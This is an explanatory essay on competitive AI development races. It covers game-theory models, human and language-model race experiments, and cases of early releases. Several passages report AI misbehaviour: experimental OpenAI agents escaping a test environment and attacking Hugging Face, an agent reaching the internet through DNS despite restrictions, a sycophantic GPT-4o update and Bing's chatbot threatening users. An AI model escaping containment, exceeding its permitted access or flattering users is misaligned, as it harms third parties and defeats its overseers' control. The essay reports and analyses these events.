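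Under the paper's formulas for this case, pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the value of winning. It is the best reply even to a racing rival if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. A clear lead makes restraint easier. If one state would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does once the harm exceeds about 1.4 times the value of winning. The trailing state, knowing this, also pauses once the harm exceeds about 3.6 times that value. Between those two levels, only the trailing state races.

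These thresholds assume that the race ends with the first success. The paper acknowledges that a losing state might still build its own system, which would change the risk and the states' choices.

### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Tan expects a limited AI accident, such as a system cutting off power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, to have little effect by itself, though many people expect such a warning shot to make developers more careful. The accident may convince developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that only raises D, which does not affect when they deploy. If each developer thinks its own system is the safer one, the saviour premium grows and the race speeds up. In Tan's view, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs.

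But an accident would probably also lower estimates of π, the chance that a system is safe, and π does not cancel. If both developers' estimates fell from 80 to 50 percent, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 20, because a system that is less likely to work is a less attractive prize. An accident could also give both developers the same evidence at the same time, which would help them coordinate in a stag hunt. The prediction that warning shots fail therefore applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

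After OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, two of its staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). If the statement is accurate, the incident slowed one leading developer. But it doesn't show that fear of a shared catastrophe was the reason, because OpenAI also faced costs that its rivals did not, such as damage to its reputation. In Tan's model, private costs can delay deployment.

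### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is a liability that falls only on the developer that deploys an unsafe system. Because the follower does not pay it, it does not cancel. With no share for the follower, a liability of P changes the preemption threshold to

V = (I + (1 − π)P)/π

Tan's target is the value at which the two developers' combined payoff is zero. In the example, this value is 62.5 because the developers together lose 200 in a catastrophe. Reaching the target requires a liability of 2D, which Tan calls the "double liability rule".

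Tan admits nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule is most useful for severe but survivable accidents, and that smaller liabilities would still narrow the suicide region. Since no court would function after an existential catastrophe, he wants developers to put up the money beforehand, through catastrophe bonds or escrow accounts. They would forfeit it if they deployed a system without independent safety certification, even if no harm followed.

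Because this version penalizes every uncertified deployment, the penalty can be much smaller than in the formula, where the developer pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. In the example, a certain loss of 40 has the same effect on timing as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. The practical version is therefore more affordable than the double liability rule suggests, although 40 percent of the cost of a global catastrophe is still far more than any company could pay.

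Liability also does not reduce the fear of losing. At the new threshold of 62.5, the leader and the follower both expect a payoff of −20. Deployment no longer reduces the developers' combined welfare, since the liability is paid to someone else, but a developer still deploys at an expected loss because following would be no better.

Prize-sharing works on the other side of the calculation. If the follower receives a large enough share of a safe system's value, being second is no longer a disaster. The share needed to reach the same target is

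S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is 40 percent in the example and about 44 percent if D doubles. At 40 percent, the preemption and survival thresholds meet at 62.5, and both developers expect to break even. The suicide region therefore closes completely, without anyone having to deploy at a loss. The required share approaches one half as the catastrophe grows. With an equal split, neither developer would ever want to go first, since the follower would get half the value without paying for deployment. Tan considers some excess delay a useful margin for error, because developers can recover from a late deployment but perhaps not from an early one.

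Rivals can share profits by contract more easily than they can share power. Tan argues that the race is winner-takes-all because AGI would give its owner military and political dominance, but such an owner could refuse to share its profits. A promise to share them is most believable when winning brings mainly money, and that is also when losing is easiest to bear.

Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with monitoring. A leader with reliable evidence that its rival is far from ready could spend time on safety. Near the end of a race, however, a trailing developer could learn from the same evidence that it is about to lose, and release an unsafe system first. Sharing the prize would reduce its incentive to take that gamble. This part of the argument goes beyond Tan's equations, in which both developers are equally advanced and the follower never deploys.

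Kapelko objects that all these remedies need an authority able to coerce the competitors, and no such authority exists above states. He proposes a voluntary broker that would help AI developers share computing power and data, charge them a fee and spend it on safety research. Better safety would lower the survival threshold until the suicide region disappeared. But the shared resources would also speed up development, and some safety research makes AI more capable. If too much of the money went to such research, the broker would make the race worse.

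## Do people who are falling behind take bigger risks?

The models described so far predict what a calculating competitor would do. Most of the evidence about what real people do when they fall behind comes from wars, investment funds, banks and sport rather than AI. Many take bigger risks, but others become more cautious. What they still have to lose seems to explain much of the difference.

### Leaders who are losing wars

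Gambling for resurrection means taking a large risk in the hope of escaping a failure that otherwise looks almost certain. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) write in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that the phrase has for decades meant excessive risk-taking by troubled banks. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little of their own money left in it, so they gain if a gamble succeeds, but depositors or the government bear most of the loss if it fails.

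The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). In their model, a leader knows more than the public about how a war is going, and the public removes leaders whose wars end badly. A leader who expects to lose office anyway has little to fear from a worse defeat, and may keep fighting when peace would be better for the country.

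The enmity scale can be used to measure how far a leader's interests diverge from the country's. Suppose a compromise peace is 30 percent as bad for the country as total defeat, but the leader expects the same punishment after either. If total defeat counts as the disaster, e is 0.3 for the country and 1 for the leader. If half of all offensives change nothing, then under the last-resort condition the country would tolerate a 15 percent risk and the leader a 50 percent risk.

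Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that the incentive depends on the type of government. Democratic leaders usually lose only their office after a modest defeat but could suffer worse after a disastrous one, so they have a reason to settle. Dictators can often survive a modest defeat by repressing their opponents. Leaders between these extremes risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat. Goemans compared Germany, Russia, France and Britain during the First World War and found that the German government wanted more from a peace settlement as its prospects worsened. It hoped large gains would prevent a revolution at home.

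Germany's submarine campaign of 1917 is an example of such a gamble. The British blockade was causing severe food shortages, and German leaders doubted that they could win a long war. The head of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. This required submarines to attack merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning, which would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had opposed the plan, but in January he gave way, calling it Germany's last card. The campaign began on 1 February and sank more than 800,000 tons in April. The United States declared war on 6 April, Britain organised its ships into convoys and kept fighting, and Germany lost the following year.

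The decision came from both desperation and overconfidence. Bethmann Hollweg thought Germany had few other options, and the navy was promising victory by a set date. A more accurate forecast might have changed the decision. We can't tell from one case how often losing leaders gamble, and leaders who settle a losing war attract less attention than those who escalate.

### Funds and banks

Investment funds provide far more cases. Investors put much of their new money into the funds with the best results for the calendar year, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to take bigger risks. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds losing at mid-year tended to increase the volatility of their returns more than the mid-year winners did.

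This result compares two groups, so it could mean that the losers took more risk or that the winners took less. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argue that the winners took less. In their model of three or more competitors, everyone takes as much risk as possible from the start. A leader with a large enough lead then protects it by taking no further risk, while the trailing competitors can't increase their risk because they are already at the maximum.

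Chen and colleagues tested the model with daily data from 1999 to 2022. Leading funds did reduce their annualised volatility after June, by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, and those with the largest leads reduced it most. But trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.34 points. The model doesn't explain this, and Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with poor results may have been afraid of losing their jobs. They also cite earlier studies that found no extra risk-taking by trailing funds, or found it in some years and the opposite in others.

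Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, had already found evidence that job security matters. When the danger of dismissal outweighed the rewards for good results, managers who were behind at mid-year took less risk relative to those who were ahead. When jobs were safer, trailing managers took more risk to catch up. Trailing managers are therefore most cautious when a failed gamble could lose them a job they would otherwise keep, whereas Goemans's leaders expect to lose everything unless they gamble.

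Distressed banks don't generally gamble for resurrection, even though researchers first used the phrase for banks. Ben-David and colleagues examined distressed banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods with financial crises but different regulations. In both, distressed banks slowed their lending, issued new shares and cut dividends. In a later version, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), they conclude that the incentive to gamble does not, on average, dominate these banks' decisions. Regulators, managers' own interests and the value of staying in business all discourage it. The average could still hide some banks that gamble, and in an AI race one reckless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

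### Weightlifters

Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can see how much risk they choose before the outcome is known. In finance, researchers usually have to infer risk from results. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses data on 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has six attempts, and only successful lifts count, so a heavier weight counts for more if lifted but is more likely to fail and add nothing.

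Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete's choices at different ranks within a single competition, so differences in ability can't explain the result. Athletes in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than they did in first place, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank below sixth place, and athletes below seventeenth took no more risk than leaders. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, the first rank without a medal.

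This pattern resembles the theory that a trailing competitor gambles only if it still has a reasonable chance. The athletes' reasons are different, though, because a failed lift harms nobody else. An athlete in twentieth place may see little to gain from attempting a heavier weight that could still fail to win a medal.

Athletes near the top also performed worse. At a given weight, an athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to psychological pressure on the leaders. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) examines pressure from higher- and lower-ranked rivals separately, and finds that both lead lifters to attempt heavier weights. Being chased, like being behind, can therefore increase risk-taking.

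Other sports don't always show the effect. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* reports a natural experiment in which researchers found no extra risk-taking by professional teams that had fallen behind and had "nothing to lose".

### The race model behind the AI experiments

Recent experiments on AI races build on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B, earning smaller amounts along the way. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs money and advances it one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and advances it s steps (s > 1). An unsafe developer may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p if it always works unsafely, and half of p if it works unsafely half the time.

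Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when players tend to imitate those who earn more. Their model has three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional strategy that starts safely and then copies the rival's last choice.

In a short race, the prize is so large that the other earnings hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and share the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. Each therefore expects (1 − p)sB/(2W). Both do better by working safely when

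p > 1 − 1/s

Safe development can fail to spread even when this condition holds, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. In units of B/W, a safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)s against a safe rival and (1 − p)s/2 against an unsafe one. Adding up each developer's earnings shows that safe development does better when 1/2 is greater than 1.5(1 − p)s, or

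p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers would earn more if they all worked safely, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. The zone grows as the number of competitors rises, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. In long races, earnings during the race matter more than the prize, and safe strategies usually spread.

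Han and colleagues say that, below 33 percent, regulation would reduce welfare, because unsafe development brings the prize sooner at limited risk. But their measure of welfare counts only the competitors. The thresholds for short races stay the same when setbacks also harm other competitors, but that analysis still leaves out people outside the race. The model is therefore a poor guide to when regulation is unnecessary for AI systems that could harm the public.

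Developers in this model never react to being ahead or behind. Those who use the conditional strategy respond only to their rival's last move. An experiment with people can show whether they copy their rivals, as the model assumes, or take bigger risks when they are behind.

### An AI race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other player. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. They could see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

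| A player's choice | Steps forward | Earnings if the rival is safe | Earnings if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

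The supplementary material gives formulas for players who never change their choice. Over the expected nine rounds, a player earns on average:

| Choices throughout the race | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, unsafe development is the best choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt. But real players could change their choice during the race. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Some unsafe choices therefore made sense even in the most dangerous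 version.

### What the human experiment found

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they would play.

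The payoffs may explain part of the first result. After nine rounds of mutual unsafe development, a loser keeps 18 units, a winner has 118 and a winner with a setback has nothing. On the enmity scale, e is 100/118, or about 0.85. A player who would otherwise certainly lose should therefore accept up to an 85 percent risk of a setback to be certain of winning. At the players' average rate of unsafe choices, the risk was about 33 percent in one group and 51 percent in the other, so winning was worth the risk in both.

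Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than players in the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and most of its data was collected later. The differences are no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and for the pairing of players.

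The rival's last choice was the most reliable predictor of unsafe development. In the most detailed regression, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about 80 percent, if the player had chosen safe development in that round and the gap between the two was average. (The odds are the probability of an unsafe choice divided by the probability of a safe one.) This fits the copying strategy in the earlier model.

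Even this result was exploratory, since the researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed. In the regression they had planned, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057). The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if no real effect exists. The planned regression allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards unsafe development, so the stronger association in the other regressions may come partly from differences between pairs, and not only from players copying each other.

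The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the player who was further behind was more likely to choose unsafe development next. This effect was significant when the regression included each player's first choice of the race (p = 0.048), but not when it left that choice out (p = 0.113). The coefficients of the significant version imply quite different effects after other choices:

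| Choices in the previous round | Odds of an unsafe choice when one step behind, relative to being level |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 1.34 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 1.08 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 0.84 |
| Both unsafe | 0.81 |

After an unsafe choice, players who were behind were less likely than players who were level to choose unsafe development again. Most choices in the experiment were unsafe, so the last two rows cover most decisions. In simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead tended to take slightly more risk.

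The paper's title therefore claims more than the data show, but falling behind could still have a real effect. Every unsafe choice moves a player forward an extra half step, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead. This could hide a tendency for other players to gamble when they fall behind. A stronger test would give randomly chosen players a head start, so that their position did not depend on their earlier choices.

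Fernández Domingos and Han also extended the evolutionary model with a strategy that starts unsafely and then copies the rival. When its players strongly imitate successful ones, the model predicts nearly universal unsafe development at a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent. The participants' choices changed far less across these risk levels. The model fits their choices best when its players imitate success only weakly and often try strategies at random, so the fit modestly supports the idea that people were following these strategies.

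### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against itself, and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

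The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The figures for people cover the second round onwards.

| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

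Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with risk. It chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, a change that its 33 percent average does not show.

People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns, and the human participants showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns in 95 percent of its races, and Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two. A model can therefore match the human average without reproducing the range of human behaviour, including that of the unusual people who might matter most in a real race.

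The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When its instructions described a risk-tolerant executive, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. As in the human experiment, the leaders' higher rate may arise because unsafe choices put players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices varied little with its position.

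Instructions about the executive's risk tolerance mattered far more than position. Changing the description from the least to the most risk-tolerant raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results show how readily the models follow a character description, but provide little evidence about any stable attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly calculated how the race would change after a round only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but five of the seven were also small, inexpensive models, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "frontier."

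### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

In both AI experiments, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and a player could avoid it entirely by losing. In a real race, the winner's system could harm the loser too, which makes gambling more attractive. But people may also be more careful when their choices endanger others, and neither experiment tested this.

The stakes were also tiny. A participant who lost everything in the race gave up a few pounds they had not owned beforehand, and still received a fixed payment for taking part. Wars, funds and banks involve much larger stakes, but researchers can't randomly assign leaders or managers to winning and losing positions. Evidence from these settings is therefore more realistic, but it shows less clearly what causes people to gamble.

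Participants also decided alone, within two minutes. In a company, executives, safety staff, investors and a board may all influence a release, and they have different things to lose. The studies of funds and banks suggest that these differences matter a great deal. A chief executive who expects to be dismissed for coming second may gamble like a losing war leader, while a manager whose job is safe unless a release goes wrong has a reason to wait. Whether a trailing company gambles may depend more on what the decision-maker personally stands to gain or lose than on the company's place in the race.

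Finally, players could see exactly how their rivals had behaved. AI companies can usually see when a rival releases a model, but not how much testing came before it. If companies copy each other, as the players seem to have done, a company may cut its own tests in response to a rival's fast but careful release.

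## Have AI companies released systems too early because of competition?

On several occasions, AI companies have released systems that their own testers thought were not ready. Proving that competition was the reason is harder, because a company may also hurry to keep a promised launch date or to start earning money. In the best-documented cases, there is evidence both that the company cut testing or overrode a warning and that it did so because of a rival.

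### Microsoft and Google in 2023

The first rush followed the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch that a race was starting that day, and told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Within days the chatbot had threatened users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could provoke such answers, and limited each conversation to five questions. Nadella's remarks link the launch to competition with Google unusually clearly, but there is little evidence that Microsoft neglected testing. The company had tested the chatbot before launch and, by its own account, had not fully foreseen how people would use it.

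The evidence about Google is stronger, because it released a chatbot despite a specific warning while it feared a rival. Its managers had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, and it opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tried Bard shortly before the launch had called it a "pathological liar", and that its advice on scuba diving could have led to serious injury or death. Reviewers had judged that Bard was not ready, but the head of their team overruled them. She said the decision was not hers alone. Google presented Bard as an experiment, and the consequences of the launch were mostly embarrassing.

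### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the process (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 they sometimes had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

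A company can shorten testing without making it worse by automating some of the work. But some OpenAI researchers also told the newspaper that the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as its models helping people make biological weapons. If they were right, OpenAI saved time but knew less about the risks. Competition plausibly led to the reduced testing, but the evidence for this is the company's general situation, not a record of a particular decision.

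Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. It withdrew the update within days and admitted that the release had been the wrong decision. OpenAI did not mention a rival in its explanation. A company without competitors could make the same mistake if it trusted users' approval more than its testers' doubts.

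Other companies published their safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before the model's safety documentation, and xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the company had already tested Gemini, and that it was launching models faster to keep up with the industry. Competition may therefore have delayed only the documentation. But other companies could not check whether Google had done the testing, and might have concluded that it had tested less than it had.

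Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is clearer evidence of haste than of danger. Many observers thought Meta had fallen behind, and users found the new models weaker than advertised. Meta had earned a high place on a popular ranking with a specially tuned version that differed from the one it released. The main complaints were about the models' quality and Meta's honesty. Meta later postponed the largest model in the family, reportedly because its performance was disappointing.

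### The 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far happened during testing, before any release. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

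Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

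This is good evidence that a release date outweighed a safety warning. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the executives reportedly mentioned a schedule but no rival. It also doesn't show that the measures the employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The courts have not ruled on the case.

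OpenAI was still testing the models, so the attack came from what Gan calls step hazard, the danger of development itself, and not strictly from a premature release. But a release date can create danger long before the release, because a company rushing to meet it may supervise its tests less, and testing a powerful model is dangerous if the model can escape. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues leave this out, because they treat a system as dangerous only once somebody deploys it.

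### Do trailing companies test less?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison of leading and trailing companies. The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, but an independent panel of seven experts graded the nine companies in the July edition from A to F. The risk assessment grade reflects how thoroughly each company identifies and tests for dangers in its current flagship models.

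| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models and also have the best grades for risk assessment, which suggests that trailing companies test less. The reviewers found no data from xAI on whether its models could do AI research, and no procedure for how a dangerous test result would affect a decision about release.

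Falling behind may not be the cause of the low grades, however. The grades partly measure openness, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai did answer it and still received an F for risk assessment, so not answering can't explain all the low grades. A lack of money can't either, since Meta and Alibaba are large companies. Weaker models may also need less testing, but that is a poor excuse for a company that publishes a model's weights, because it cannot take them back.

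Changes over time would be better evidence, but they are mixed. xAI and Meta were both trying to catch up with the leaders, yet since the previous edition, in December 2025, xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh and Meta has risen from sixth to fourth.

A good grade also gives limited assurance of safety. The index used evidence up to 3 June and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. None of the nine companies had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model would help people who wanted to do harm. OpenAI disclosed that its model was broadly used inside the company before outside testers finished their work. If OpenAI needed those tests to know whether the model was safe, its staff were using it too early.

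The leaders also face competitive pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause, and some now make their conduct depend on what competitors do. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sat on the panel, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the index's findings, which show that companies have weakened their promises but not that any has released a system it knew to be unsafe.

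### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

Companies also hold systems back, though delays usually attract less attention than failures. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, the model in Ding's example. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser and could exploit them without human guidance, for under $50 in some runs. In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security.

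Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales by restricting Mythos, which is evidence against the view that companies always release as soon as they can. But a company that restricts a release can still work with selected customers, and it gains publicity for having a model too powerful to sell openly. The suspension of Fable 5 is also hard to interpret. The government used an export-control order, so it may have been more worried about who could use the model than about whether Anthropic could control it.

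OpenAI has gone further by delaying some of its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

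OpenAI gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI confirmed that rating two weeks later in *Path to Astra*, which says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the new precautions, adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

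Anthropic did not pause in response. According to Axios, it argued that its own safeguards prevent the behaviour that might make a pause necessary. So OpenAI slowed down without a matching promise from a close rival, which a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do. But its situation was unusual because the attack had already exposed it to lawsuits and public anger. OpenAI could also keep selling the models it had already released, because the pause applied to training.

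The second pause came a month later. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it closed the gap. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the escape suggests the improvements announced in August were insufficient. OpenAI had resumed work before it could reliably contain its models, although nothing it has published suggests that it hurried because of a rival's progress.

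The second pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and a version of Astra was public by November. Bostrom estimates that current leads between developers are a few months, so a leading company could stop for four weeks and probably stay ahead. The pauses are evidence of restraint, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if making a system safe took a year.

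Companies have also paused or delayed work in smaller ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to write new tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the company delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

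### Why the market punishes ordinary faults more than disasters

A company has commercial reasons to be careful even when no rival agrees to wait. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points to customers' preference for safe products, liability law and regulation. The market can react very quickly to a visible fault. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope.

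Customers and investors have much more trouble judging the risk of a rare disaster. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every thousand conversations and has a million conversations a day, it gives a thousand harmful answers a day, and the company soon hears about them. Now suppose that each new model carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster. A company that releases one every month for ten years has an 89 percent chance of having no disaster in that time. If it has none, its record will look as good as that of a company that had removed the risk entirely.

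Liability doesn't depend on customers noticing the danger in advance, but it is limited by what a company can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes companies as "judgment-proof" when they can't pay for the harm they might cause. For example, a company worth $200 billion might plan a release that has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. Shareholders would therefore expect to lose money on a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though it would prevent twice that much expected harm.

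A company's incentive to prevent harm also depends on who suffers it. Trout finds that market forces support liability best for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own product, because a company that injures its customers faces lawsuits and also loses sales. People who aren't customers can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed by experimental models that OpenAI had not yet sold to anyone.

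Reputation is a weaker restraint when companies share it. Trout compares the possible effect of a major AI accident to the effect of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident that damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry. Each AI company would bear only part of the damage its own accident did to the industry, so it has too little reason to prevent one. The attack on Hugging Face has already had a similar effect. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several advocacy groups filed in November, begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents but also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants.

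That complaint seeks a court order to change the companies' conduct, while California also wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties. A company can therefore be held liable for harming people who aren't its customers, at least when the victims and the courts survive the accident. But both lawsuits came about four months after the attack, so although they may make companies more careful with the next model, they would not have helped if the first loss of control had been a global disaster.

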